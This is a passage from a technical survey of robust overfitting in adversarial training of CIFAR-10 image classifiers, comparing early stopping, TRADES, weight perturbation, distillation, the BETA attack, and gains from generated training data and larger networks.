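With early stopping, PGD training beat the published TRADES result by 1.1 points. Its clean error was 13.9%, compared with 15.9% for the repeated TRADES run. Measured with the same attack, the robust error of TRADES rose by 5.6 points, from 45.0% to 50.6%. Rice and colleagues describe a rise from 44.1% to 50.6%, or 6.5 points, but those two figures come from different attacks.

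PGD declined more than TRADES, so TRADES was slightly ahead at the end of training. Which method does better depends on when training stops.

Rice and colleagues say they used the same network as Zhang and colleagues, but they give its depth as 28 layers, while the TRADES network had 34. If 28 is correct, the PGD network was slightly smaller, so the difference in size would not explain PGD's lead.

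The PGD network that Zhang and colleagues used as their baseline had a robust error of 53.0%, 10.7 points higher than the new PGD result of 42.3%. About eight of those points come from choosing the best checkpoint, and the rest must come from other differences in training.

### How much credit the newer methods deserve

Rice and colleagues claim that early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on adversarial training. They name TRADES, adversarial logit pairing, and two methods that try to remove noise from images or from the network's internal values. They retrained only TRADES and relied on published scores for the other three.

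The problem they identified is still general. Suppose a new loss gives a robust error of 44% at its best checkpoint, and its inventors compare this with the 2017 network's 53%. They would credit the loss with a nine-point improvement, although plain PGD training reaches 42% or 43% if its checkpoint is chosen the same way. The new loss might still be useful, but this comparison can't show that.

Free training may have benefited in this way too. On CIFAR-100, it beat a PGD-7 network that had a robust accuracy of 22.76%. The PGD run of Rice and colleagues on that dataset peaked at 28.1% and ended at 21.4%. Their network and attack were different, but the PGD-7 score is closer to their final score than to their peak, so free training's surprising lead was probably over an overfitted baseline.

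Training settings other than early stopping can also distort comparisons between methods. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 published methods. Only TRADES and the method of Rice and colleagues stopped training early. The methods trained for between 30 and 300 epochs, and their weight decay varied fivefold.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which discourages large weights. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay value could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, enough to hide the effect of most new methods.

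The TRADES program also used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training. The two programs differed too in how they drew the attack's random start and handled batch normalization during the attack. Pang and colleagues found that the two groups of settings led to robust accuracies about five points apart. Batch normalization alone changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point, so weight decay is the most likely cause of the gap. Because Rice and colleagues ran TRADES with its published program, their comparison probably favoured PGD.

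Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES with better settings and got the best published AutoAttack result at the time. This doesn't fit the idea that TRADES adds nothing over PGD training stopped at the right point.

Dong and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with both methods under common settings, including the same weight decay. Their accuracies under AutoAttack give a better estimate of what each change is worth:

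| Training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| TRADES | 48.50% | 45.53% |

Stopping PGD training at its best checkpoint raises robust accuracy by 5.9 points. Switching to TRADES then adds another 1.2 points, with almost the same clean accuracy. The TRADES loss therefore seems to help, but far less than its 2019 results suggested.

### Choosing a checkpoint without the test images

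Rice and colleagues picked their best checkpoint by its error on the test set. This leaks information from the test set into the selection. A checkpoint can do well on those particular images by luck, which makes the reported error too low.

To measure the leak, they removed 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set and trained an 18-layer ResNet on the rest. They used the held-out images to choose a checkpoint before looking at the test set. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, and the lowest error of any checkpoint was 46.7%. The difference is about 20 of the 10,000 test images, much too small to explain the gains from early stopping.

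A sample of 1,000 images is large enough to avoid the bad checkpoints, because robust overfitting raises the error by several points and all checkpoints are tested on the same images. The sample cannot reliably rank two similar checkpoints, since at an error near 47%, chance alone shifts the measured error by about 1.6 points. Running PGD-10 on the 1,000 images after each epoch adds only about 2% to the computation needed to train on the other 49,000.

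Stopping the attack early, which is different from stopping training early, means using fewer attack steps on some training images, particularly at the start of training. When Pang and colleagues tried one version, clean accuracy rose by three to four points but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about two. Accuracy under PGD-10, a weaker attack, barely changed, so testing with PGD-10 alone would have missed the drop in robustness.

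### Remedies that did not beat early stopping

Early stopping discards the later part of a run. A better remedy would prevent the overfitting and let the network go on improving. Rice and colleagues tried several standard ones on an 18-layer ResNet, tuning the strength of each:

- **Weight penalties** add a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. An ℓ₁ penalty uses their absolute values and an ℓ₂ penalty uses their squares.
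- **Cutout** hides a square patch of each training image. The best patch was 14 pixels wide, which covers up to 19% of a CIFAR-10 image.
- **Mixup** blends two training images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% ship gets a label with the same proportions.
- **Unlabelled data** means robust self-training, which Raghunathan and colleagues also used, again with 500,000 extra images.

| Remedy | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Difference |
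|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.2 |
| ℓ₁ penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 |
| ℓ₂ penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 |
| Unlabelled data | 40.2% | 47.1% | 6.9 |

(Both the preprint and the published paper of Rice and colleagues misprint the ℓ₂ difference as 55.2.)

None of the first four remedies came close to early stopping when training ran to the end, and combining them with early stopping gained at most 0.4 points. Weak penalties didn't prevent the overfitting, and strong ones prevented it only by constraining the network so much that it did equally badly on training and test images. Mixup reduced the overfitting more successfully, but its final clean error was 23.3%, compared with 18.2% for early stopping.

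Unlabelled data with early stopping was the exception, lowering robust error by 6.5 points, more than any other change tested on this network. The rise from 40.2% to 47.1% in the table also has a different cause. Robust error in this run fluctuated over a range of almost ten points, even after the training error had levelled off, rather than climbing steadily. Early stopping helps here because it selects a point where the fluctuating error is low.

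The best figure may be slightly optimistic, since Rice and colleagues picked it using the test set. But it agrees well with earlier work by another group, which reached 38.5% with a larger network and the same extra images.

This fits the view that adversarial training lacks enough data. The first four remedies restrict the network or rework the existing training images, while unlabelled data adds new images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need significantly more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models.

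Early stopping only partly solves robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training.

### Why double descent does not explain it

Classical statistics predicts that test error first falls as a model becomes more complex and then rises as the model begins fitting noise. Large neural networks often show a different pattern, called double descent, in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again once the model is complex enough to fit its training data almost perfectly.

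*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes several ways to observe double descent, including making the network larger and training it for longer. Both let the network fit its training data more closely. If they were interchangeable, a robustly trained network should recover from overfitting when it is either made larger or trained for longer.

Rice and colleagues trained networks of different widths and found double descent, in which the final robust error fell, rose and fell again as width increased. The largest networks had the lowest error. Doubling the width from the usual 10 to 20 lowered the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, and the best error from 43.2% to 41.8%.

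Wider networks performed better, but networks of every width got worse late in training. The gap between the best and final checkpoints was 8.2 points at width 10 and still 7.0 points at width 20. Rice and colleagues therefore concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena.

Their runs lasted 200 epochs, which Dong and colleagues suspected was too short. They trained a network of width 5 for much longer, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. After about 1,000 epochs, its robust error started to fall again. They argue from this that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over training time.

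The second descent depends on the learning-rate schedule. Dong and colleagues also saw it with cyclic and cosine schedules, but not within 1,000 epochs when they cut the learning rate in steps, as Rice and colleagues had done. They think the very low rate late in training may only delay it. Rice and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for runs of normal length, but not for every run. The second descent has little practical use unless it ends below the first minimum, which a network can reach with about a tenth of the training.

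Adding training data can produce a similar curve. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) proves that, in the models it analyses, more data always helps if the attacker is weak. With a stronger attacker, more data can help, then hurt, then help again, and with a very strong one it mostly hurts. The large gain from unlabelled images suggests that an attacker limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is not in the very strong group.

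### When more computation makes a network less robust

Training with PGD-10 for 200 epochs takes 2,200 passes per image by the K + 1 rule. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had its lowest robust error after little more than half of these passes. The rest of the run used nearly as much computation again and raised robust error by 8.2 percentage points.

Stopping much sooner also hurts robustness. Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with PGD-7 for 40 epochs, or 320 passes, and got a robust error of 49.3%. Rice and colleagues got 46.7% from the same type of network with over three times as many passes, although the two groups tested with different attacks. More training seems to reduce robust error until shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and then to increase it.

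Using more computation in other ways did improve the best checkpoint. Doubling the network's width, which roughly quadruples the computation in each pass, lowered the best robust error by 1.4 points. Adding unlabelled images, which doubled the computation in each epoch, lowered it by 6.5 points.

Rice and colleagues trace early stopping back to statistical work from 1974, and researchers had applied it to neural networks by 1990. It added several points of robustness to PGD training and cut computation almost in half. It required only checking robustness on held-out images during training.

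## Explanations and remedies for robust overfitting

Early stopping prevents a network from learning all it could from its training images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. When its test robustness peaked at epoch 103, it classified about 60% of attacked training images correctly. By the end of training, it classified 84% of them correctly, but only 43% of attacked test images.

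Stopping early can also mean choosing between two checkpoints. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that the most robust checkpoint often isn't the one with the best clean accuracy. A remedy that let the network learn from the whole run would avoid both problems, but finding one depends on knowing why robustness stops carrying over to new images.

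### Too little data

One explanation is that robust classification is harder and needs more examples. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) credits this idea to Schmidt and colleagues, who in 2018 constructed toy problems in which adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. The best experimental support is the large gain Rice and colleagues got from unlabelled images.

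A shortage of data explains the gap between training and test robustness, but not why test robustness rises for a hundred epochs and then falls, since the training set stays the same size throughout. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) makes the related point that a network with random weights performs equally badly on training and test images, so something during training must create the gap.

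### Memorizing the hardest images

Memorization may cause robust overfitting. According to *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022), earlier studies attributed the problem to noisy labels and to networks memorizing ordinary "one-hot" labels, which give one class a probability of 100% and the others zero. Dong and colleagues also treat it as a label-noise problem. An attack can make an image less typical of its class, but its label still gives that class a probability of 100%.

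In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung looked for the training images responsible for robust overfitting. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds, and kept the version of each network from its most robust epoch. They call the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks got wrong the architecture's unlearnable set. This set contained 8,979 images for a small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for an 18-layer ResNet and 1,559 for a Wide ResNet-34-10. Most of these images are probably not mislabelled, since larger networks can learn many of them.

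Lee and Chung then built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. The more unlearnable images they included, the worse the robust overfitting became. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause directly.

The number of unlearnable images can't fully explain robust overfitting, though. The wide network has less than a third as many as the 18-layer ResNet, yet they lost similar amounts of robustness after their peaks. The wide network of Rice and colleagues lost 8.2 points, and the 18-layer ResNet of Wu and colleagues lost 8.4. Under Lee and Chung's theory, a few such images can do serious damage, but then it's unclear why adding more of them made so much difference in the experiment.

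*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that networks over-memorize particular training patterns in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting, so memorization isn't specific to robust overfitting.

### Why clean accuracy holds up

Memorization alone doesn't easily explain robust overfitting, because one might expect a network that memorizes its training images to get worse on clean test images too. *Does Order Matter* proves, for squared loss, that a sufficiently smooth model must have a gap between robust training and test loss if it fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow. But the same reasoning implies a gap in the clean loss, so it can't explain why only robustness suffers.

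Li and Li show how a classifier can memorize and still do well on clean images. Their construction has two parts:

- If the input is within the perturbation budget of a training image, the classifier gives that image's label.
- Otherwise, it gives the answer of an ordinary, non-robust classifier.

This classifier resists every attack on its training images because an attacked training image never leaves the memorized region. A new image almost always falls outside those regions, so the ordinary classifier labels it accurately but not robustly. The result is high clean accuracy, high robust training accuracy and low robust test accuracy, as in robust overfitting.

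Memorization can also require far fewer weights than true robustness. Li and Li prove that memorizing N training images of D values each adds roughly N × D weights to the ordinary classifier, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A truly robust classifier can need a number of weights that grows exponentially with D, but that result concerns the worst possible data distribution, and photographs may be much easier.

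For CIFAR-10, N × D is about 154 million. An 18-layer ResNet has only about 11 million weights and still overfits, so it presumably memorizes in a way that needs fewer weights. Size still matters, since robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.2% to 99.6% when Li and Li raised the width factor of a 34-layer network from 1 to 10.

They also analysed how training could arrive at such a solution, using a two-layer network and artificial inputs. Each input has one patch that carries the label, called the signal, and other patches of random noise. Training goes through three phases:

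1. The network learns the signal well enough to classify clean inputs.
2. Progress on the signal stalls. The attack removes nearly all of it from the training inputs, so relying on it more would barely lower the loss.
3. The network memorizes the noise in each training input, which lowers the loss on attacked training inputs but is useless for new ones.

In the final state, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero, while robust test error is at least about 50%. The analysis depends on the generous assumption that the attack can change only the signal during training, which makes the noise safe to memorize. A real attack can change every pixel.

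Li and Li's simulation adds little support. The trained network reached 98.5% clean and 17.5% robust accuracy on new inputs, but they set the perturbation budget equal to the signal strength. An attacker could therefore erase the signal completely, so no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy.

### Losing the features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, argue that networks learn features shared between classes early in training and later abandon them. For example, wheels help to tell a truck from a cat, but they also raise the score for "car". Early on, when the loss is high, the benefit outweighs the harm. Once the loss is low, a truck's one-hot label still penalizes any score for "car", so the network can lower its training loss further by ignoring wheels.

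To measure this, they used the network's last layer, which computes a class's score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the products. The list of products shows how much each feature contributed to the score. They averaged these lists over the attacked test images of each class, computed the cosine similarity between the averages for every two classes, and added up the positive values. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, so the total can't exceed 90.

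| Training budget | Similarity, epoch 10 | Similarity, best | Similarity, last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At the usual budget, the average similarity per pair fell from 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the last. The drop was smaller at larger budgets, where robust accuracy also fell less. Similarity did not drop significantly at 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with a different type of network, a vision transformer.

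But similarity doesn't track robustness over the whole run. At every budget in the table, the last checkpoint is four to six points more robust than epoch 10, despite having much lower similarity. Shared features can't account for that difference, so the network must have learned something else that helps. The experiments also don't show whether memorizing individual images causes the network to lose shared features or the reverse.

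Wei and colleagues also analysed a linear model with three classes, in which each class has its own feature and each pair of classes shares one. They proved that using the shared features always makes a correct answer under attack more likely, but that training drops them once the perturbation budget exceeds a threshold. The proof averages the loss over all possible inputs, not over a limited training set, so it shows that minimizing a robust loss can hurt robust accuracy. It does not explain why a model does well on training images and badly on new ones.

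### Softer labels and distillation

Both memorization and the loss of shared features suggest that one-hot labels are part of the problem. Label smoothing softens these labels in the same way for every image. In the three-class model, this lets the network keep shared features at larger budgets.

Knowledge distillation softens each label differently, using the predictions of a second network, the teacher. The network in training, called the student, minimizes

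$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_{\text{teacher}}(x+\delta)\big),$$

where λ sets how much the teacher counts. (The full version also divides the scores by a constant, the temperature.) Suppose the teacher gives an attacked picture of a truck 60% for "truck", 30% for "car" and 10% for "ship". With a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling until the student is 100% sure of "truck". The teacher's term is smallest when the student gives the same 60, 30 and 10, so the student has less reason to memorize the picture or to ignore its wheels. When Wei and colleagues trained with distillation, similarity between classes was nearly the same at the best and last checkpoints.

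They cite a gain from distillation of 41% to 48% in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That probably overstates distillation's value, because 41% is about what Dong and colleagues measured for the last checkpoint of PGD training. If the cited baseline is also a last checkpoint, early stopping alone would have provided nearly all of the gain.

The method behind that figure combined a robust teacher, an ordinarily trained teacher and weight averaging, and its inventors considered all three essential. Dong and colleagues found that a robust teacher alone is enough to mitigate robust overfitting if λ and the temperature are well chosen.

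Running the teacher adds one forward pass per batch. By the operation counts used earlier, this increases the computation for PGD-10 training by about 4% if teacher and student are the same size. Training the teacher adversarially adds more, doubling the total computation unless a suitable network is already available.

### When a robust teacher makes the student worse

A more robust teacher does not reliably produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung compared two published teachers, using five distillation methods with each. These are the averages for the students on CIFAR-10 at the end of training:

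| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Gap between robust training and test accuracy | 53.20 points | 28.13 points |
| Fall from peak robust accuracy | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. A network that gives one class a probability of about 99% has an entropy near 0.06, and an even spread over ten classes has an entropy of 2.30. So the first teacher put almost all the probability on one class for images that the students could not learn, while the second teacher's predictions were close to an even spread.

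Lee and Chung explain the difference with a version of Li and Li's signal-and-noise model. Some training inputs carry a signal that the student cannot represent, but the confident teacher can. The teacher's near-certain predictions on these inputs act like one-hot labels, and the student can match them only by memorizing noise. An uncertain teacher gives less definite predictions on these inputs, so the student can leave them unlearned. Consistent with this explanation, students of the uncertain teacher did not reach 100% robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10.

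The two teachers also differ in size and training data, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that confidence is the cause. In a second, better-controlled experiment, Lee and Chung used two checkpoints of the same PGD-trained network as teachers. The best checkpoint reduced the student's overfitting, while the last checkpoint, which had overfitted, made it worse.

Early stopping would have helped the students of the confident teacher considerably. Their robust accuracy fell 6.7 points more than that of the other students, a difference equal to about two-thirds of the final gap under AutoAttack. The remaining third would persist even with early stopping, so these students were probably worse even at their peak.

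The average with the uncertain teacher, 50.59%, is above the 47% to 49% that other groups measured for plain PGD training with early stopping on an 18-layer ResNet. The best of the five methods reached 52.73%. This is a real gain over early stopping, but the comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher, a much larger network.

Lee and Chung propose choosing a teacher by attacking the unlearnable images with PGD-10 and measuring each candidate's entropy on them. A single PGD-trained network is enough to find a usable set of these images. Across a range of published teachers, student robustness rose with the teacher's entropy and fell with the teacher's own robustness. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) keeps the confident teacher but reweights the training images, and reports that this greatly reduces robust overfitting.

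### Flatness and adversarial weight perturbation

Another explanation is that the network settles in a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Good results on the training images may then not carry over to other images.

Wu and colleagues tested this by moving a network's weights in random directions and plotting the adversarial loss. Earlier attempts had found no clear connection to overfitting, apparently because they reused adversarial examples made for the original weights. Wu and colleagues instead recomputed the attack after every move. The loss surface was flat until the best checkpoint and became steadily sharper afterwards, as the gap between training and test robustness grew. TRADES and training with unlabelled images also gave flatter surfaces and smaller gaps than plain PGD training.

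A flat loss surface goes with a small gap between training and test robustness, but a small gap doesn't guarantee high test robustness. PGD training with early stopping had the flattest surface of all the methods compared, but not the best test robustness, because it had also learned less about the training images. Flatness also doesn't explain why training moves toward sharp regions. Memorization could be the reason, and sharpness a symptom of it.

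Their remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\|.$$

Here v is a change to the weights, and the constraint limits it in each layer l to a small fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights. Each image gets its own perturbation δᵢ, but all the images in a batch share the same v. For each batch, the program does the following:

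1. Run PGD-10 to find the perturbed images.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights that increases the average loss on those images, scaled to the limit.
3. Compute the training gradient at the changed weights.
4. Undo the change and apply that gradient to the original weights.

If a layer's weights have a norm of 50 and γ is 0.005, step 2 moves them by 0.25. The network can then reach a low loss only where all such nearby weights also give a low loss. Step 2 adds one pass to the existing 11, an increase of 9%. Wu and colleagues measured about 8% more training time.

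The table compares the best checkpoints on CIFAR-10 with and without the method:

| Training | Network | Test attack | Early stopping | With weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 18-layer ResNet | PGD-20 | 52.79% | 55.39% |
| PGD | Wide ResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | Wide ResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| TRADES with unlabelled images | Wide ResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | 59.53% | 60.05% |

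The gain over early stopping is between 0.5 and 3.1 points. Comparing last checkpoints would make it look much larger. For the 18-layer ResNet, robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 44.44% to 54.73%. The gain over early stopping is smallest when training includes unlabelled images, which suggests that extra data and flatter minima partly solve the same problem. On SVHN, the method added almost six points to the best checkpoint's robust accuracy, but robust accuracy still fell by 3.3 points after the peak.

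Random changes to the weights don't work nearly as well. They had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the surface as much as the adversarial changes did at γ = 0.005, and at that size they made the network hard to train. Wu and colleagues' theory bounds the robustness gap by the average rise in loss under random weight changes. They argue that reducing the worst-case rise also controls the average, but this doesn't explain why reducing the average directly should fail.

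### Weight averaging

Weight averaging may also lead to flatter minima. Late in training, the weights move around from batch to batch, and their average tends to lie closer to the middle of the region they cover, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. Averaging also smooths out random differences between checkpoints.

How well weight averaging prevents overfitting depends on when averaging starts and how quickly old weights fade from the average, as Dong and colleagues point out. If each new set of weights counts for 0.05%, the average mostly reflects the last 2,000 batches. With batches of 128 images, that is about five epochs of CIFAR-10, while robust overfitting continues for a hundred epochs, so the averaged weights eventually overfit too unless training stops. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* describes a stronger version that frequently replaces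 the current weights with the average and continues training from there.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging raised PGD's robust accuracy by 6.2 points. But other groups got better results without averaging than Pan and Yao did, and compared with those results, the gain over early stopping is closer to two points. Weight perturbation adds about as much, but averaging takes even less computation.

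### BETA and the choice of loss

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) attributes robust overfitting to the loss that the attack maximizes. Cross-entropy is a surrogate for the classification error and, suitably scaled, an upper bound on it, so lowering cross-entropy in training also limits the error. But an attack can raise this bound without causing a misclassification.

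Suppose there are ten classes, the first is correct, and an attack can produce either of two predictions:

| Prediction | Correct class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | No |
| B | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | Yes |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy chooses A, which the network still classifies correctly, and misses the error in B.

Robey and colleagues therefore give the attack a different goal from the training. Their attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), maximizes the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It runs separately for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, the perturbation that reaches it causes an error; otherwise, no allowed perturbation can. The network then trains on the perturbed image with cross-entropy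 as usual. Because the attack and the training use different measures, the contest between them is no longer zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss.

The guarantee requires finding the true maximum, but gradient steps may not find it for a neural network. Cross-entropy is also usually less misleading than in the example. Wu and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network had 55.79% accuracy under 100 attack steps with cross-entropy and 54.19% under 100 steps with a margin loss. The cross-entropy attack missed 1.6 points of errors, which seems a small flaw to cause an eight-point decline.

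Robey and colleagues report that BETA training eliminates robust overfitting, and they infer that the wrong surrogate caused it. Even if the decline disappears in their CIFAR-10 runs, that inference is too strong. Weight perturbation cut the 18-layer ResNet's decline from 8.4 points to 0.7 while its attack still maximized cross-entropy. A poor surrogate may contribute to robust overfitting, but most of the decline can be prevented without replacing it.

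BETA also improves little on early stopping. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) describes its robustness as comparable to that of ordinary adversarial training with early stopping. BETA's main practical advantage is that it avoids the need to choose a checkpoint, but choosing one takes very little work. With ten attack steps for each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10, BETA needs 91 passes per batch, while ordinary adversarial training needs 11, so it takes more than eight times the computation. With the 99 wrong classes of CIFAR-100, it would need 90 times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

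## What extra data and computing power added

Most of the methods described so far change the attack, the loss or the weights, and the best of them beat early-stopped PGD training by only a few points. Training bigger networks on many more images brought much larger gains. RobustBench ranks published CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. In its April 2026 table, the early-stopped PGD network of Rice and colleagues reaches 53.42%. The best network trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images uses the same architecture and reaches 58.09%. The best network overall reaches 73.71%.

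Four years of new methods therefore added 4.7 points, and larger networks trained on more images added another 15.6. This is the strongest evidence that the field's progress did not come from new ideas alone.

### The steps to 73.71%

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training set. Rice and colleagues later used the same approach to cut their robust error to 40.2%. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) combined extra photographs with a much larger network. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the extra photographs with 1 million computer-generated images, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) used 100 million.

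*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) then used a better image generator. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) produced the current leader. All these networks are Wide ResNets, and the table lists each one's depth in layers, then its width.

| Year | Work | Network | Added images | AutoAttack |
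|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 34-10 | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 70-16 | Photographs | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 70-16 | 1 million generated | 64.20% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 70-16 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
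| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

Several of these papers have more than one entry on RobustBench, which helps to separate the effect of the network from that of the images. In the 2020 work, the 70-16 network reached 57.14% without extra photographs and 65.87% with them, a gain of 8.7 points. A 28-10 network, with about a seventh of the weights, reached 62.76% with extra photographs, 3.1 points below the larger network. The larger network's lead was 3.5 points with a million generated images and 2.7 with a hundred million.

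The second entry on the leaderboard shows why small differences at the top should be treated with caution. MeanSparse adds an operation to the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that operation, using a technique from Athalye and colleagues, lowered the score to 73.10%, below the network's score without the operation.

### Images from a generator

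A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. It learns to do this from real images, in this case CIFAR-10's own training set. The generated images therefore give the classifier a very large number of plausible variations on photographs it already had, so RobustBench does not count them as extra data.

The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a standard network extracts from generated and real images. It is zero if the statistics match exactly.

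The quality of generated images seems to matter more than their number. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a 28-10 network with 20 million generated images and reached 67.31%. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues had reached 63.38% with the same type of network and five times as many images. Other changes in training may explain some of this gain, but *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) describes a more controlled test. The researchers sorted six million generated images into ten equal groups by how hard they were to tell from real ones, then trained an 18-layer ResNet on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training set. Robust accuracy differed by up to four points between the most and least realistic groups.

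### More training on the same images is not enough

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) came close to separating the effect of data from that of compute. (This is not the group behind adversarial weight perturbation.) They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. They ran every experiment for 1,000 epochs and changed only the share of generated images. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under the PGD-40 attack.

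| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

With the same amount of training, generated images raised robust accuracy by 17 points. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues always tested the last checkpoint, and the network without generated images had probably overfitted badly by then. But the best RobustBench entry without extra images reached 58.09%, still far below 73%.

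Generated images can also make longer training useful. Rice and colleagues' network, trained without them, became less robust in the second half of its run. When Wu and colleagues used generated images and tripled training from 2,000 epochs to 6,000, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by just over a point, from 71.31% to 72.52%. So the extra compute helped, though only slightly, and only after researchers had thought of training on generated images.

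Extra images also reduce the trade-off with clean accuracy, as Raghunathan and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues' best network labels 95.76% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench, though that network might also improve with more images.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more compute would solve the problem. They made 238 training runs, using more than 10²² floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) in total. The networks ranged from 6 to 316 million weights, and the training sets from 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of the generators, with image quality ranging from an FID of 35.54 to 1.65. Nearly every image appeared only once in a run.

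They took their training recipe from Wang, Pang and colleagues. It uses a ten-step attack, the TRADES loss, weight averaging and a cyclic learning rate, all older than the recent records.

Their main equation has the same form as a well-known scaling law for language models, with added terms for image quality. With N weights, D training images and an FID of q, the predicted test loss is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

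The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third depends only on image quality and sets a minimum for the loss. Worse images raise that minimum and make the second term smaller, so adding more of them helps less.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of the constants to 40 runs with their best images, and the two quality exponents to runs with three other sets. The equation then predicted the losses for two sets they had held back. To turn a loss into an accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their results:

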